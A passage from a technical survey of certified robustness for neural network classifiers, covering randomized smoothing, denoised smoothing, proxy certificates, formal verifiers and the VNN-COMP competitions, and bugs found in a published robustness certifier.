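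$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$
Otherwise abstain.

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p \ge 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 1.16$, about four times the 72/255 that the example requires. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to A, the lower limit on $p$ is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15, so estimating $p$ from samples reduces the radius by only about 0.01 here.

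The certificate applies only to $g$, so the base network $f$ may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.07. But noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 28 in a 32×32 colour image, and a perturbation of 0.07 barely changes the distribution of noisy copies that the network classifies.

### Why the radius holds

With two classes, the proof asks how badly things could go for a fixed perturbation $\delta$. The votes establish only that $f$ answers A on a share of at least $p$ of the noise centred on $x$. We need to know how small A's share could be when the centre moves to $x + \delta$. Among all base classifiers with the same share around $x$, the worst is the one that answers B wherever the move raises the density of the noise most, which is as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$. Its decision boundary is a flat wall at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of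 $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. When the centre moves towards the wall, A keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example with $p = 0.99$, the wall is 1.16 away, and a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the expression is a proven lower bound on that distance for boundaries of any shape. The argument uses no property of $f$. One can also read the result as a Lipschitz bound, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without further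 knowledge of $f$, because for any longer perturbation $\delta$, some base classifier has the same vote shares around $x$ but a different majority at $x + \delta$.

With more than two classes, the procedure counts every vote not for A as a vote for a single rival.

### What a finite number of votes can prove

Suppose the base classifier answers A on every possible input. The robust radius is then infinite, but the certificate is not. After $n$ votes that all agree, the lower limit is

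$$p = \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, $p$ is about 0.99993 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 3.81. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no certificate can exceed about 1.9, however robust the model is. Extra votes raise this limit very slowly. Going from 3.81σ to 5σ would take about 24 million votes in total.

Lowering the error rate takes much less extra computation. When all votes agree, the number needed for a given radius is proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of votes. Hu and colleagues object that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. The guarantee is weaker than an absolute one, but the size of the error rate seems to me a minor problem compared with the number of votes needed.

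The error rate matters more when an attacker can resubmit a borderline input, because 1,000 fresh certifications at $\alpha = 0.001$ have up to a 63% chance of overstating the radius at least once.

### Abstention and cost

Using a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to collect 100,000 votes for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Answering without computing a radius is much faster. An ImageNet answer from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000.

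A designer can therefore certify a test set once and use fewer votes in operation. If an attacker perturbs an image by less than its certified radius, the system returns the certified class or abstains, except with probability $\alpha$. Where abstaining does harm, the attacker can still exploit it. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie, and the system then abstains most of the time.

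### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Smoothing is only useful if the base classifier recognises very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers don't. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$. At a radius of 0.25, smoothing certified 4.8% of images with an ordinary network and 51.8% with a network trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues also trained their base classifiers on noisy images, and certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

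*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining by putting a purpose-built denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover an image $x$ from a mixture

$$\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

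where $a_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. Smoothing produces $x + \sigma\eta$ instead. To make the two match, one picks the step at which $\sigma^2 = (1-a_t)/a_t$ and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$. For $\sigma = 1$ on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, $a_t$ is one half. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The proof is unaffected, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

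Diffusion models usually generate pictures in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues run theirs only once per noisy copy. The result is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, whereas the full process adds sharp details that can turn the picture into something else. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ from 64% with a single step to 73%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

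Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helps. When Carlini and colleagues trained one only on noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images denoised at that level, compared with 72.3% when the diffusion model was trained on the full range.

### Choosing the noise level

A larger $\sigma$ raises the maximum radius that can be certified and lowers the share of votes needed to certify a given radius. To certify 72/255, A needs 87% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.25$, 71% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 61% at $\sigma = 1$. But more noise destroys more of the image, so fewer votes are correct. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results, which used 10,000 votes per image, show both effects.

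| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the limit is 3.2σ, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three rows. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result by any method, and the 54.3% at 1.0 is more than twice what the largest LipNeXt certifies at that radius. These two figures come from different rows. At a radius of 3.0, the 13.1% was below the 23.4% of an earlier method that trained its networks on noise, probably because the denoiser adds content that was not in the original input when the noise is very strong.

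*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those where the classifier's confidence suggests that the denoiser added something that wasn't in the original image. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every radius on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the 71.1% is probably no longer the record.

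For the example's 32×32 images, a small $\sigma$ is enough. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a fine-tuned classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. The second figure meets a requirement to protect 60% of images, at 3.5 times the foreseen perturbation. The classifier had first learned from a much larger image collection, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 63.8%.

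The best $\sigma$ also differs from image to image. Choosing $\sigma$ for each image without certifying the choice would break the proof, because an attacker might change the choice by altering the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with a second smoothed classifier that chooses the noise level and certifies its choice. If the choice cannot change within one radius and the answer cannot change within another, the smaller radius is a valid certificate. Each stage gets half of the permitted error rate.

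On ImageNet, their fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In their own test of Carlini and colleagues' method, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified more images at the first two radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but none at 2.0. Choosing $\sigma$ for each image therefore helps designers who need to certify images over a wide range of radii rather than at a single required radius, and it takes about 60% more time.

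### Why smoothing is weak against max-norm budgets

Gaussian smoothing proves robustness within an $\ell_2$ ball, and Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that the vote shares cannot prove anything beyond that ball. By the same conversion as for the example's required radius, a certificate covers a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a 224×224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of a third of a brightness step per colour value, and a radius of 3.0 covers about two steps. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.6, and the classifier would recognise few images with that much noise.

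The loss is also large for small images. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of the images at a radius of 1.75, while the leading network on RobustBench stays correct under attack on 73.7% at the 8/255 budget.

Larger images tolerate more noise, so higher resolution reduces the max-norm budget less than the formula suggests. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image produces a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise. If the smaller image is enough to identify the object, $\sigma$ and $R$ can be four times larger at 224×224 than at 56×56. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times larger, the max-norm budget is the same at both resolutions.

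Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distance measures. Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that random smoothing might be unable to certify max-norm robustness for high-dimensional images. Lin and colleagues also attribute the small max-norm radii in their tests to theoretical limits.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the thousands of runs with Laplace-bridged smoothing, which runs the network once and computes how its internal features would respond to a tiny change in the input. The method assumes the features respond to the noise in the same proportion, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the scores. It then replaces the normal distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet takes little time, and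 the usual formula turns the resulting vote into a radius.

The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one small network. Lin and colleagues also report certifying 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 without training on noise.

That accuracy is suspicious because direct sampling certified only 4.8% for a network of the same design, also without noise training, and 100,000 real votes give a close estimate of the true shares. For most images, then, the Dirichlet distribution does not describe how the network votes under noise. The approximation assumes small noise, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise has a length of about 28. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error of replacing the normal distribution with the Dirichlet one, but that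 limit does not cover the earlier assumption of a proportional response. The radius formula makes no deduction for either error. The 99.9% confidence level applies to samples from the Dirichlet distribution, so the result is an estimate of a radius, not a certificate in the sense used here.

### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) argue that most inputs are clean, so computing a full certificate for each one is wasteful. Their alternative is a *proxy certificate*, a rule that needs little computation, such as "accept the answer if the classifier's top probability exceeds $\lambda$". The designer sets $\lambda$ on a sample of ordinary unlabelled inputs to keep the average rate of false approvals below a chosen limit. A false approval is an accepted input whose answer has been changed by a perturbation. They acknowledge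 that this method gives up the guarantee for each individual input.

The sample contains no attacks, so the calibration has to allow for them, and the mathematics of smoothing supplies the allowance. Suppose the permitted rate is 5%, the attacker's budget is 0.14 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. In the simplest version, the rate on noisy copies of the clean sample must then be at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 2.7\%.$$

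The table gives their ImageNet results for this case. In the last row, the system computes the full certificate whenever the low-compute rule rejects an input.

| Method | Runs of the network per image | Share of images accepted | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | for each input |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | on average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if rejected | 829 | 72.4% | on average |

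Of the 51 runs, 50 choose the label and one checks it. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so up to 9% of the 56.1% that the proxy accepts could be false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input, class or group, and that the rate can exceed 5% for a particular calibration sample.

A guarantee that holds only on average gives weak protection against an adversary. This one holds when the attacker chooses the perturbation, but only if the clean input comes from the same source as the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose among thousands of clean images will pick one on which the proxy fails. Proxy certificates therefore suit systems in which attackers cannot choose the starting input, or in which a few percent of undetected failures are tolerable.

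### An intrusion detector

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies smoothing to language models that read a description of a network connection and name the type of attack, if any. A remote attacker can set some features of the connection, such as the destination port and packet sizes, but not others, such as the server's replies. Li adds noise only to the features that the attacker controls directly, which are 14 of the 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, so the certificate covers only changes to those 14. With so few dimensions, converting a max-norm budget to a Euclidean one multiplies it by only $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$.

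Training on noise was again essential. At a radius of 0.05, it raised certified accuracy from 20.6% to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and from 14.4% to 68% for Qwen3-8B. On another dataset, both models stayed at 10% or less after the same training, but reached 76% and 69% when Li doubled the number of noisy copies.

The choice of features affected the score less. Adding noise to a random set of features gave an average of 72.0% across six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 70.0% for adding it to the same number of features that the attacker controls. The attacker-controlled features are preferable because their certificate describes changes an attacker can make.

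Each vote requires running a language model with 8 billion weights, so Li used only 200 votes. With 200 votes and $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.456, which is also the median certified radius for LLaMA3-8B. At least half of its certified connections therefore reached this ceiling, so the median reflects the number of votes more than the strength of the model.

On CIC-IDS-2018, an attack with a max-norm budget of 0.05 failed on 91.4% of the connections that the smoothed detector had classified correctly beforehand, while the detector's certified accuracy at 0.05 was 67.5% of all connections. Li cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. The certified figures match those of Qwen3-8B, which classified about 79% of connections correctly under noise, so roughly 72% of all connections were classified correctly both before and after the attack. The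 certificate also measures distance in $\ell_2$ norm. A max-norm change of 0.05 to 14 features can have an $\ell_2$ length of 0.187, and at that radius the certified accuracy is 55.0%. On a like-for-like basis, the gap is therefore about 17 points instead of 24. The attack was also fairly weak, because it was made for a different model and transferred to this one, so a stronger attack could bring the 72% down towards the certified 55%.

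## Proving a margin with formal verification

A Lipschitz certificate is only useful if the network's training kept its constant small, and randomized smoothing certifies the averaged system rather than the network inside it. Formal verification works on an ordinary trained network as it stands. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and a description of a set of inputs, and tries to settle by calculation whether any input in the set changes the answer. If $R$ is the set and $y$ the expected class, the answer is safe when

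$$\min_{x' \in R} \big( F_y(x') - F_j(x') \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

When $R$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a test image, a proof gives that image a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. $R$ can also be any other set described by linear inequalities, including the whole range of conditions that a system is expected to encounter in use.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

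Given enough time, a *complete* verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that gets a different answer. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown". Running a complete verifier with different values of $\varepsilon$ can find the robust radius to any precision, while an incomplete one gives only a lower bound.

The activation functions make verification difficult. A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged (active) or returns zero (inactive). Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear function and standard solvers can find its minimum quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

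No known method avoids this in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the complete problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by showing how to write the logic problem 3-SAT as a verification question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write "not c" as $1-c$. For a clause with the three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the expression

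$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all are false. Adding up $n$ clauses gives a network whose output reaches $n$ only when the input satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that quickly decided whether any input reaches $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, and with it every other problem in the class NP.

The proof also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues print accepts 0.5, but requiring $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be zero works, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The other half of the proof is easy, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

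NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function, and it repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit, considering its active and inactive states separately, only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

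### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Incomplete verifiers avoid checking every combination of active and inactive units by computing bounds on each unit's output. For example, a network might have inputs (0.5, 0.2), each of which can move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Its hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and the answer is safe if their sum exceeds 0.7.

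Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the first unit is at least 0.1 and the second at least 0.5. The sum is therefore at least 0.6, which is not enough to prove the margin.

The trouble is that the first unit is lowest when $x_2$ is 0.3 and the second when $x_2$ is 0.1, and $x_2$ can't be both. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each unit as a formula in the inputs. Both units stay positive throughout the region, so their sum is

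$$(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1,$$

which is at least 0.8, and the answer is safe. If we let the inputs move further, interval bounds can prove safety for changes below 0.075, and linear bounds for changes below 0.15, which is the true robust radius in the max norm. In deep networks the slack in interval bounds usually grows from layer to layer.

A unit whose input $z$ can have either sign needs an approximation. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

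$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses such lines separately for each unit, and also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. To find a lower limit on a score difference, it starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, layer by layer, until only a linear expression $a \cdot x + b$ in the inputs remains. The lowest value of that expression within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ is

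$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |a_i|$$

in the max norm. For $\ell_2$, the length of $a$ replaces the sum. In the example $a$ is (2, 0), which gives $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$.

### Branch-and-bound in α,β-CROWN

Suppose the same network has inputs (0.5, 0.4), each of which can change by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the answer is safe if the sum stays below 1.5. The quantity $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, so the first unit may be active or inactive. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1.8 on the sum. Using the upper line for the first unit, $0.625(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1875$, lowers that limit to 1.55. Both limits are above 1.5, so neither proves that the answer is safe.

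*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is active, the sum is $2x_1$, at most 1.4. If it is inactive, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$, at most 1.3. Both bounds are below 1.5, so the answer is safe. When a branch stays undecided, the verifier splits it again on another unit. For networks with few inputs, it can split the range of an input instead.

The limit of 1.3 is higher than necessary because it occurs at (0.7, 0.6), where the first unit is active, and that point belongs to the other branch. In the inactive branch, $x_2$ is at least $x_1$, so adding $\beta(x_2 - x_1)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ never lowers the sum there. The maximum of the new expression is therefore still a valid upper limit. With $\beta = 1$, the expression becomes $2x_2$, which is at most 1.2, the exact maximum of the sum in the inactive branch.

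*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds this adjustment into the backward pass for every split unit. Any non-negative $\beta$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the program can tune both by following gradients without risking a false proof. The method no longer needs a linear programming solver for each branch, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods and passes some smaller networks to an exact solver. If someone stops it early, the weakest bound among the open branches is still valid, so it also serves as an incomplete verifier.

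### Certified training

Networks that behave alike can differ in how easy they are to verify, and a trainer can choose an easier one. For example, the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ gives the same output as the first example's two units throughout that example's region, and even interval bounds find its exact minimum of 0.8. *Certified training* pushes a network towards forms like this. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack has found, whereas certified training uses the loss at the worst scores that the bounds allow. The certified training loss is an upper limit on the true worst loss, so reducing it improves what a verifier can prove.

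Interval bounds are the usual choice because they need little computation, but training on them alone lowers accuracy a lot. MTL-IBP therefore combines the interval loss with an ordinary adversarial loss. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP as state of the art. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 64×64 images in 200 classes. All perturbation budgets are in the max norm.

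| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

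The undecided images in the first two rows matter more than the difference in certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust. Across all six networks, the 2,994 undecided images took about 35 days of computing time. A Lipschitz-bounded network, by contrast, certifies an image in a single run.

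Certified training targets max-norm budgets directly. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certifies 35.5% of images, compared with 8.8% for Sun and colleagues' smoothing at about the equivalent $\ell_2$ radius. At 2/255, it certifies 66.0%. The largest LipNeXt would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 111/255 to cover the same changes, and it certifies at most 55.8% there. The smoothing system and LipNeXt both certify $\ell_2$ distances, so the comparison does not extend to Lipschitz networks designed for the max norm. Certified training greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The standard network trained for 8/255 classifies 57.2% of them correctly, compared with 93.7% for the RobustBench leader.

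These max-norm certificates don't cover the example's required $\ell_2$ radius of 72/255, so a designer who needs it would do better with a Lipschitz-bounded network or smoothing.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property to check over a region of inputs, and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

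In most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds an input that refutes it.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked 7 tools on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer teams had voted for. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both years, solving 2,575 of 2,699 regular cases (95.4%) in 2025 and 3,164 of 3,373 (93.8%) in 2026. The 2026 regular track added several harder benchmarks, so the drop does not mean that the tool got worse.

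| Tool, 2026 regular track | Cases solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The number of cases it solved was within 2% of the winner's, and none of its answers were penalised. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs PGD, then computes linear bounds with an optimised $\alpha$, and never branches. It still solved 46% of the cases, including 149 of 150 on a benchmark of malware classifiers. That benchmark is therefore too easy to separate the better tools.

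The overall percentages flatter the field. Nearly a third of the 2026 cases come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without them its share is 90.9%. Results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark (2026) | Weights per network | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
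| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 cases, and in some the attacker can change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, but attention involves products and exponentials, which are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. Several benchmarks also leave out images that simple linear bounds can certify, so these percentages are not certified accuracies.

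### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026 the organisers penalised the tool Agate 955 times, and its developer traced the problem to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. False proofs are more serious, because a designer would rely on them. NNV finished first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025 with 190 proofs for 200 cases. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, counterexamples refuted 19 of those proofs and NNV's score on the benchmark fell to zero. SobolBox, which relies on sampled points and so cannot prove anything, had 437 penalised answers under the same rule.

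Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One encodes 3-SAT formulas whose solutions the organisers know. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where PGD is unlikely to find them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT received 8.

An outstanding result is hard to judge when a benchmark has no cases designed to expose false proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT received penalties for 10 answers.

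The main lesson Ladner and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues drew in both years was that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. They also want less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks, a fixed set of cases to measure progress from year to year, and stricter tests for false proofs. Eventually, they would like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A designer can get part of this benefit today by running two independent tools and attacking every region that either tool marks as proved.

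### ACAS Xu and the verification of a whole region

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

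Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations cannot exclude a wrong answer at some point between the tested ones, so Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties over continuous ranges of all five inputs. These are six of them:

| Property | Region | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear" stays within a fixed limit (a low score means good advice) | other aircraft over 55,900 feet away and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
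| "Clear" never has the worst score | the same | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| The advice is not "clear" | 1,500–1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching | 42 | all proved |
| The advice is not "clear" | 1,500–1,800 feet directly ahead, moving away more slowly | 42 | all proved |
| No strong turns | large vertical separation, any direction, up to 60,760 feet | 1 | unfinished |
| "Clear" or "weak left" only | large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left", other aircraft behind to one side | 1 | violated |

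Reluplex proved the other four properties, each on one network. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, it proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and left 5 unfinished. One of the proofs took 50 hours. By 2026, three tools could solve all 186 cases in the competition's version of this test, including the five that Reluplex left unfinished, within a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The counterexample to the last property in the table was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property occurred because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable and changed their minds about the requirement.

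Katz and colleagues also checked ordinary robustness around five arbitrary points on one network. Two of the points had an adversarial input within a max-norm distance of 0.05, and the other three had none within 0.1. These checks cover only a small box around each point. The proofs in the table hold for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the region, including any that an attacker might produce by feeding the aircraft false sensor readings. The designer of such a system can add a safety margin by verifying a larger range of inputs than the aircraft should ever encounter.

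The proof still has to cover the right region of inputs. In the third property, both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they close the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. A warning then comes too late for a turn to help, and the proof does not cover the earlier moments when it would. None of the ten properties establishes that following the advice prevents a collision. That would require a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

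Whole-region verification works here because five numbers with clear physical meanings describe the situation, but no list of inequalities defines the set of all photographs of a car ahead. One competition benchmark avoids this problem by placing an image-generating network in front of the network under test. The combined network has five inputs, one for the distance to the car and four for the surroundings, and the verifier checks whether the distance estimated from the image matches the input distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cases in 2026. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce within the region, but it may not cover every image from a real camera.

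## Checking what a certificate covers

Lipschitz bounds, randomized smoothing and formal verification all rest on valid theorems, but a designer receives a number that a program has calculated for one network, one region and one test set. An assessor deciding whether to accept that number should ask the questions below. Each has exposed a fault or a gap in practice.

### Is the certifier's code correct?

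In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable faults in the certification program published with GloRo, a training method for Lipschitz-bounded networks. To demonstrate one, they trained an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubled every weight in the last, which leaves the network's Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The program certified 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust at $\varepsilon = 1.58$ in $\ell_2$. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%. Someone could post such a model online, and anyone who checked it with this program would believe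 it was robust.

The cause was a guard against division by zero. The program used the *power method* to estimate how far each layer can stretch a vector. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then rescales the result to length 1. When rescaling, the program divided by the length plus $10^{-9}$ instead of the length alone. When a layer's weights are tiny, the length is far below $10^{-9}$, so the vector shrinks towards zero and the estimated stretch shrinks with it. The Lipschitz constant then comes out too small and the certified radius too large.

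The second fault was that the program certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary and has a robust radius of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on three image datasets. The third fault was a rounding error that reduced the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights to zero.

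### Does the estimate approach the Lipschitz constant from above?

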